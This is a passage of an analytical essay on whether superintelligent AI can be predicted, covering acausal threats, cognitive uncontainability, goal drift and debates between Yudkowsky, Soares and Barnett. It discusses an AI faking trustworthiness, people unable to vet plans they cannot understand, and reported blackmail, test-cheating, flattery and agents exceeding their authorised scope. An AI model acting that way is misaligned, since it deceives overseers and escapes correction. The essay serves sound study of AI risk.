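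However, these guarantees are *asymptotic*, meaning they hold only in the long run and set no date by which the forecasts must be good. If someone replaced the first trillion days of prices with random numbers, the algorithm would still count as a logical inductor. The known algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast made this year will be good.

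The guarantees also concern long series of questions whose answers become known over time. The first superintelligence would be a single case at the start of such a series, with no earlier results to correct the forecaster's mistakes. Even well-calibrated forecasts may contain little information, like the 5% that a novice gives each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves. If no fast trader could find a pattern in a superintelligence's choices, a logical inductor's forecasts of them would be similarly uninformative.

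### When a stronger agent gains by being predictable

A stronger agent may want a weaker one to predict it. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent sees an open box containing £1,000 and a closed box. It can take both boxes or just the closed one. A predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

The predictor in this story is usually far more powerful than the agent. The *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem reverses this. Each can read the other's program, but only the agent has enough time to run the program it reads. Suppose the agent reasons as follows.

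1. I will run the predictor's program and find out what it predicted.
2. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so taking both boxes will get me £1,000 more than taking one.
3. I will take both.

The predictor can see from the agent's program, without following the calculation, that the agent will take both boxes whatever the prediction is. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets £1,000. A much simpler agent, programmed always to take only the closed box, gets £1,000,000.

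The predictor relies on a general fact about the agent's design, like the parent that reasons about all of its child's actions at once. This doesn't contradict Vinge's Principle, because a choice between two boxes is not a rich domain. Predicting that choice doesn't give the predictor any of the agent's other abilities.

The stronger agent would do better if it committed, before running the predictor's program, to taking one box. Updateless decision theory recommends something like this for information that an agent observes. Here the agent must also ignore the result of a calculation it could easily do. It isn't obvious which other calculations it should ignore, since an agent that ignored all of them would be useless. People sometimes face a milder version of this choice. A stallholder who is very good at haggling may still earn more by refusing to haggle, if customers know she refuses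 and don't waste her time.

Being predictable helps an agent only when others reward predictability. A chess player has no such reason to reveal her next move. Even in Newcomb's problem, the agent would do best by convincing the predictor that it would take one box and then taking both. The predictor therefore needs to distinguish a program that will take one box from a program that only appears as if it will. A superintelligence that wanted people to trust it might make some of its behaviour easy to verify, but people would still have to verify it.

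### Trade and threats without contact

The weak predictor in Newcomb's problem can read the agent's program. Some writers have asked whether people could predict a superintelligence they had no contact with, perhaps because it was in another part of the universe or did not yet exist. If so, the two might be able to trade, with each doing something the other wanted because it expected the other to do the same. This is called *acausal trade* because neither side's action causes the other's.

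A threat could work in a similar way. Someone imagines an agent that would harm people who refused its demands, and obeys it to avoid the harm. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it.

The magic-compression argument matters in practice here because such an offer or threat can affect someone only through her model of the agent behind it. Suppose a favour would cost her £1, and she hopes for a favour worth £100 in return. Let *p* be the probability that the distant agent helps her if she does the favour, and *q* the probability if she doesn't. On average, she gains only if (*p* − *q*) × 100 is more than 1, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than one percentage point. If she thinks the agent is 60% likely to help her either way, she should not do the favour. The calculation for a threat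 is the same, with the harm she would avoid in place of the £100 favour.

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, starts from the view that people have too little computing power to trade with superintelligences in this way or to receive threats from them. In another discussion on the forum, a commenter explains why this limit would protect people. A superintelligence would do best if a person believed its threat and it never spent resources carrying it out. To tell a real threat from a bluff, the person would need a far more detailed model of the superintelligence than she could have. The superintelligence would know this, so it would gain nothing by following through.

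Similar reasoning applies to trade. An AI that would keep a bargain has a good reason to make itself easy to understand, but an AI that would cheat has an even stronger reason to look as if it would keep the bargain. Someone who can't tell the two apart can't base her behaviour on which one she is dealing with.

A worried participant replies that a detailed model may not be necessary. People can't predict Stockfish's exact moves, but they know that, all else being equal, it is more likely to sacrifice a pawn than a queen. The participant thinks it is similarly safe to guess that a superintelligence would want to exist, and therefore that it would want people in the past to help bring it about. The participant adds that even a 1% chance of terrible punishment would be worth worrying about.

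Another participant accepts that we can predict some things about a superintelligence, such as that it won't travel faster than light and will probably want matter and energy. But although people have well-tested theories of physics, and both theory and long experience of chess, they have nothing comparable for bargaining without contact. A superintelligence might also have been through the equivalent of millions of years of history and several revolutions in its understanding of the world.

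It is also unclear what anyone should do in response to a threat. Suppose one possible AI would punish people who did not help create it, and a rival AI would punish those who did. The worried participant doubts that the two threats cancel out, since far more people have thought about the first. The reply is that people's awareness of a threat has very little effect on which AI somebody eventually builds.

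The Stockfish example shows that a person can know something about an agent without knowing its exact moves. But to take a threat seriously, she needs some idea of what the agent would do if she obeyed and what it would do if she refused, and knowing the value of a queen doesn't give her that. A superintelligence's desire to exist gives it a motive for making the threat, but doesn't establish that it would carry out a punishment once it existed, when the punishment could no longer affect its creation. That depends on fine details of how it makes decisions, which a compressed model would probably lose. The sceptics therefore have the better case, though they haven't proved that the difference between *p* and *q* is exactly zero.

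People could also adopt a policy of ignoring all such threats, which would make issuing them pointless. *Is acausal extortion possible?* objects that nobody can be 100% sure of sticking to a policy. That is true, but if people usually ignore the threats, there is still less reason to make them.

The same post suggests a way around the limit on human computing power. In its example, an alien no cleverer than a person controls an obedient superintelligence. The alien uses it to simulate many other worlds, finds a person in one of them who has thought of this possibility, and decides to torture copies of her unless she does what the alien wants. She might be one of the copies. The post argues that she could model the alien, since it is not a superintelligence, and that on the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics such an alien is certain to exist somewhere.

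This doesn't solve the problem, because the person may have enough computing power to model an alien of ordinary intelligence but has no information about this one. If every possible alien exists somewhere, so does one who would punish her for giving in. The post's answer is that the aliens' demands would not be random, because many of them would want similar means to their ends. But predicting that agents tend to seek resources wouldn't tell her what any of them would want from her in particular.

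People might instead leave acausal trade to an AI they build. Participants in a related discussion note that humans can't currently make their decisions depend on those of distant aliens, so any such deal would fall to a successor. The successor could have trouble too, because inventing plausible trading partners is much easier than working out which ones exist. One participant compares this to a gas released long ago from the corner of a chamber. Someone could easily draw a realistic arrangement of the molecules today, but would find it far harder to pick out the arrangements that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

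A reader's comment on *acausal normalcy*, a post that participants in the dispute also cite, describes the evidence from this kind of cooperation on Earth as mixed. The reader recalls that such cooperation seems unreliable among small numbers of people, though there are arguments that it works in elections with a few million voters. A voter may vote partly because she expects many people who think like her to make the same decision. She doesn't have to simulate them because she can use her own reasoning as a model of theirs, but she has no such model of a superintelligence.

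## Where forecasts in outline fail

A forecaster can predict the result of an agent's actions without knowing the actions only if she knows what the agent wants, that it has the relevant skill, and that this skill is enough to get the result. She may be wrong about all three with a superintelligence, because it could use means she has never heard of and change its goals as it learns. Some writers conclude that its effects on the world are as hard to predict as its thoughts.

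### Options that nobody has listed

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when a predictor can't hold all its possible strategies in her mind, and so can't say exactly what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, because she can't imagine everything it might do. She can easily contain it away from the board, because she knows, without needing to understand chess, that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

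Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, but an agent can be unpredictable without being uncontainable. A woman whose brother is allergic to nuts may be unable to predict which of ten dishes he will order. If none of the ten contains nuts, she can still predict that he won't have an allergic reaction, because she knows all his options and the result she cares about is the same for each.

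An incomplete list of an agent's options is most damaging to forecasts that the agent will fail. Suppose a bank's security team blocks every route into the vault that it can think of. The team can conclude that nobody will get in only if it has thought of every route. A forecast that a brilliant burglar will get in requires only that one route exists, and the forecaster doesn't have to know which.

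Options that forecasters haven't listed make a superintelligence more likely to get what it wants, so it is riskier to predict that something will stop it. A sixteenth-century general couldn't have predicted nuclear weapons, but he could sensibly have predicted defeat if he had learned that he was about to fight a twenty-first-century army. He would have done much worse at predicting what the battlefield would look like afterwards.

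A predictor may also think her list is complete because she has defined the domain too narrowly. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that works out how to use its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts the predictor doesn't and can use them in strategies she wouldn't recognise as successful even if she saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool his house. He could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but if he saw an unexplained drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think the device would work.

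This is worse than the chess novice's position, since she can usually recognise a checkmate once somebody points it out. It also weakens the safeguard of having people approve each of a superintelligence's plans before it acts. They might approve a harmful plan because they couldn't tell what it would do.

A predictor in this position will also misjudge what skill can achieve. The eleventh-century householder would probably have said that nobody, however clever, could talk to a friend across the sea, and he might have believed that a sufficiently learned man could turn lead into gold in a furnace. A modern forecaster could likewise underestimate some abilities and overestimate others.

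Some limits, such as the speed of light, hold whatever strategies an agent has. AI Impacts suggests there may be tighter limits as well. If the best possible performance at some task is only slightly better than a human's, strategies the forecaster didn't list will make little difference to the result. In a game like pinball, chaos prevents anyone from planning far ahead, so a machine would have to beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. The second method suggests that being unable to predict the ball far ahead may not limit the score much.

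AI Impacts also reports an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that high ability matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible and people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. This is weak evidence about superintelligence because the data cover only humans. The data also concern who gets these jobs, not how well they do them, and voters may care about other qualities.

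### Is any mind beyond human understanding?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, denies that any mind could be qualitatively beyond ours. Physics Today's review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes its theme as the universality and unlimited problem-solving ability of reason. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

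Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can do whatever any other computer does, given enough time and memory. Deutsch replies in part that human brains are computers of this kind, so other minds can be ahead of us only in speed and memory. People can add to both, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper.

Deutsch thinks that if people couldn't understand some part of the world even with more speed and memory, that part would have no explanation. He compares believing in a realm that only superhuman minds could explain to believing in the gods of Greek myth.

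In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about anything a person can. He concludes that our brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can remove those limits. On this view, the eleventh-century householder only lacked an explanation, which a patient teacher could have given him.

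Commenters on the LessWrong post dispute both parts. One points out that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and that people can't wipe and reprogram their brains. A limit on memory restricts which theories a person can consider, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but with no idea why he was doing it. He thinks a person who carries out a superintelligence's reasoning step by step may understand it no better.

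Deutsch's defenders answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it, and that he claims people can explain everything, a stronger claim than that they can compute everything. But computer science supports only the claim about computing. As one critic notes, if there were an idea that no human could think of, no human could name it as a counterexample. Deutsch may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could check. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a critic of Deutsch's book answers yes.

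The magic-compression argument doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute, because premise 1 is only about how much computation a brain can do before the answer is due. Someone who would need ten years of study to understand a superintelligence's plan can't predict it this afternoon. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that any technology that makes computers faster than brains could also make our thinking just as fast. His interviewer, Patel, doubts that people can expand their brains so easily. Even if they could, a person with an expanded brain would no longer be the predictor in premise 1, and the superintelligence could expand too.

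Deutsch still expects an AGI's choices to be hard to predict without running it, and says that nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. But universality would help a forecaster a little. If every thinking being creates knowledge in basically the same way, as he believes, ideas such as culture, disobedience and morality should apply to all of them.

Deutsch makes forecasts in outline on this basis. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some people are, but thinks AGIs who are full members of an open society would have no inherent tendency to violence. He also thinks forcing a mind to pursue a single goal would make it worse at overcoming unexpected problems, so he isn't worried about an AGI that turns the planet into paperclips. His evidence is that prehistoric societies suppressed new ideas and made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. This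 evidence covers only one species and depends on his own explanation of a period that left no written records.

### Goals that change as a mind learns

Deutsch also doubts that a thinking machine would keep a fixed goal. An AGI playing chess might decide halfway through a game to make the most interesting moves instead of the winning ones, or might invent a new game. He regards objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and improves as it goes. If this is right, a forecaster could identify a mind's goal correctly today and still be wrong about what it will do later.

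Bostrom expects the opposite, because an agent can usually achieve more of what it wants if its future self wants the same things. But an agent can want to keep a goal without knowing what keeping it would involve. Suppose a girl believes that whales are fish and promises never to harm a fish. When she learns that whales are mammals, she has to decide whether her promise still covers them. Either decision would be loyal to her goal, so nobody could have predicted her choice from the promise alone.

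A writer on LessWrong argues that a highly capable mind would face such changes constantly. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge.
2. Gaining that much knowledge changes the mind deeply, including parts that an observer would have thought fundamental.
3. So much deep change implies that the mind is strongly pursuing goals and applying them to everything, including its own design.
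4. No feature of the mind will therefore last unless something makes it last.
5. Anyone who wants a feature to last, such as a refusal to kill people, has to know what kinds of feature can.

Alignment theorists call a feature *reflectively stable* if a mind that can examine and change itself would keep it. The argument implies that a forecaster needs a reason to expect that a refusal to kill would survive, beyond having seen it in today's system. It doesn't establish that the refusal would disappear.

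One reader found steps 2 and 3 too unclear to assess. To explain what deep change means, the writer describes a program that keeps several hypotheses and adjusts their probabilities as evidence arrives. Its beliefs may change completely, but its rule for adjusting them stays the same. The writer doesn't think this fixed rule solves the problem, because the program would eventually do its real thinking elsewhere, and the hypotheses it actually considered would no longer be the ones labeled as hypotheses.

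Another reply was that even an extremely capable mind would see little point in repeatedly rebuilding itself from scratch. The writer partly agreed, and guessed that whatever determines a mind's final effects on the world would eventually stabilize. This concession is important because a forecaster who cares about the final result can ignore the changes before it. But she would need to know what state the mind would settle into, and its present goals might be a poor guide.

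Other participants hoped people could avoid the problem by keeping control of how an AI updates its goals. One of them still worried that a system that never stops learning might come to think the word "human" applies mostly to certain artificial minds. If its goal was to protect humans, it could then stop protecting us without changing the wording of that goal, much as the girl could stop protecting whales.

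The more a mind will learn before the outcome, the more likely a forecast is to fail. A five-year-old who wants to be an astronaut will probably want something else by the time she is twenty, but a passenger can safely assume that the friend driving him to the airport will keep trying to get there. Elapsed time is a less reliable guide to how much a superintelligence will learn, because it might learn more in an afternoon than a person does in fifteen years.

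Forecasts based on instrumental convergence are less vulnerable to changes in a mind's goals, because they don't depend on a particular goal. A mind that was unsure what it wanted might even gather resources first and work out its goals later, as a student may save money before choosing a career. But how far it would go to get those resources depends on what else it cares about, and that could change too.

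### The prediction paradox

In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than giving them the right goals. They start with a *target set*, the set of outcomes that people would accept. It might include every future in which humanity survives, or only those in which an AI never lies to its operators. Calling a system safe means predicting that its behaviour will lead to outcomes in this set.

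They think this leads to a paradox. Judging a system safe requires predicting what it will do, but more intelligent systems are harder to predict. They doubt that an AI would be very intelligent if a much less capable system could easily predict its behavior. Safety would then be hardest to establish for the systems where it mattered most.

The argument seems to conflate predicting actions with predicting results. A club chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate this reply. They agree that nobody has to predict every output, but they doubt that knowing a system's goal helps, because they see only three ways to understand what a goal is.

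| What a goal is | Why they think it doesn't help |
|---|---|
| A summary of what the system tends to do | To know the goal, people would already have to know how the system behaves |
| Something the system learns in training | People can't be sure that it has learned what they intended |
| Something engineers write into the system | It would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to do it |

Their example of a learned goal is a robot that trains by finding a red square in a maze. After release, it might start painting the ground red, because it had learned to like the colour and not to solve mazes. This example makes the middle row of the table convincing, and the last row fits today's language models. The first row is less convincing. They say that rabbits want carrots in the sense that rabbits tend to eat them, but someone who has seen a rabbit eat a hundred carrots isn't reasoning in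 a circle when she predicts that it will eat another. Her forecast may be wrong if the rabbit is ill or the carrot is an unfamiliar kind, so the difficulty is whether the future will resemble the past.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss an earlier proof that no single program can decide, for every possible AI, whether it is safe. The proof uses a hypothetical AI that runs another program and starts hurting people if that program ever finishes. Judging whether this AI is safe requires knowing whether the other program finishes, which no method can determine for every program. They accept that this doesn't settle much, because a similar proof shows that no program can recognise every working calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators.

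They therefore add an argument of their own about particular systems.

1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any method that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
4. If such a method existed, the system could use it to find out for certain, before deliberating, whether its deliberation would lead to harm.
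5. This contradicts line 1, so no such method exists.

Line 1 sounds right when the forecast specifies the whole decision. A woman who already knew for certain which job she would accept would have nothing left to think about. But she could be certain of something general about her decision and still have to make it. A chess program that considers only legal moves can spend an hour choosing one, and anyone who reads its code can prove beforehand that the choice will be legal. The program could check this proof too, and it would still have to work out which move to make.

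The argument confuses predicting a decision with predicting something about it. A system might be able to know that its decision will be harmless without knowing what it will decide, just as a chess program can know that its next move will be legal before choosing it. Harmlessness is much harder to prove than legality, because the rules of chess define a legal move exactly, whereas whether an action does harm depends on the rest of the world. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it isn't the contradiction that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim to have found.

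They concede that the argument doesn't cover predictions that fall short of certainty. You can be fairly confident that you won't have ice cream for dinner without having thought about dinner. To argue against probable safety, they rely on the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as the system. If so, we would need to predict a superintelligence's controller as much as the superintelligence itself. But a thermostat keeps a room warm with a model that contains only the room's temperature, so a lossy model is sometimes enough for control, and a forecaster doesn't have to control anything.

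They make a stronger point about the burden of proof. If an AI could end human life, its developers should have to show that it is safe and be able to say how likely their predictions are to be wrong. Nobody has a reliable way to do this for a superintelligence. This supports caution even if the paradox fails, because being unable to tell whether something is dangerous is a good reason not to take the risk.

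### Can an unpredictable mind be predictably dangerous?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that we can't see past an "epistemic event horizon" to the behaviour of minds smarter than ours. They decline to put a probability on catastrophe, but they think their argument should make us consider it more likely. They can hold this view without giving a number, just as someone who finds that her smoke alarm has no battery should worry more about fire, however likely she thought one was before. But she already knows that fires kill people, and their argument likewise requires some prior reason to expect a superintelligence to be dangerous.

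This leads to the consistency objection, that anyone who calls a superintelligence unpredictable can't also predict that it will cause a catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu come close to making it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), where they quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and, in the same sentence, "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that nobody could test this theory. But a critic can also ask how anyone who doesn't know what an AI will want can be nearly certain that the result will be terrible.

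In *Are you just pessimistic?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a reader with a milder version of this worry. Everyone agrees that the future is hard to predict, so the reader sees little reason to prefer either the optimists' hopeful stories or the pessimists' frightening ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their case depends on the arguments, not the stories.

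Someone can be unsure of the details and still be sure of a result. A lottery player who can't predict the winning number can be almost certain that it won't be hers. Similarly, if only a tiny fraction of the preferences an AI might have would be good for people, not knowing which ones it will have is a reason to expect trouble. But the lottery player knows how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair. To reason the same way about AI, a pessimist has to show that good preferences are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

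Barnett and colleagues dispute both points. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which produced people who love ice cream, a result that would have been hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only an animal's genes, which don't store what it learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. If someone grows up in a culture where everybody thinks lending at interest is immoral, we can confidently predict that she will think so too.

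Their comparison is a good reason not to treat an AI's preferences as a random draw. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a child, unlike an AI, starts with a human brain. Even with a child, knowing her opinion of moneylending doesn't help us much to predict how she would behave if nobody could stop her.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also point to the chess engine Stockfish, an example they use in the online material for If Anyone Builds It. People can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it assumes that the AI's goal is known. To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster must either know that the AI's goal is bad for people or show that nearly any goal would lead it to seize power. Critics of instrumental convergence deny that anyone has shown the second.

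Critics of the comparison with chess also argue that an AI and humanity might both benefit from the same outcome, whereas in chess one player's gain is the other's loss. They add that there might be many AI systems with different aims, not a single opponent, and that even an AI that "won" might end up with more resources than people without killing anyone.

Defenders point out that the end of a process is often easier to predict than the middle. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Critics answer that physicists have a well-tested theory of radioactive decay, while nobody has a comparable theory of what happens after people build a superintelligence. They add that a good theory of an outcome usually also predicts some of the steps toward it. For example, an astronomer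 who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it should appear next month.

Someone may still predict a result long before knowing the steps. Leonardo da Vinci reasoned from the flight of birds that people could fly, and he was right, although his designs were nothing like modern aircraft. But he was predicting what was possible, which is easier than predicting what will happen. A similar argument may show that a superintelligence could transform the world, but not that it would kill everyone.

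Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about today's AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite behaviour in such systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings, and rare ones, and that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. They wrote this before the 2026 cases in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, though those agents weren't trying to kill everyone either. How much harm a failing would do in a far more powerful system matters more to a forecaster than whether the failing is human or alien.

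Optimists need to support their forecasts too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares object that once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, its safeguards must work the first time. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will first pass through a long middle range in which, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct mistakes during this period. That is plausible while people can recognise a dangerous plan when they see one. But if an AI in the middle range were already strongly uncontainable, people could miss the mistakes they needed to correct.
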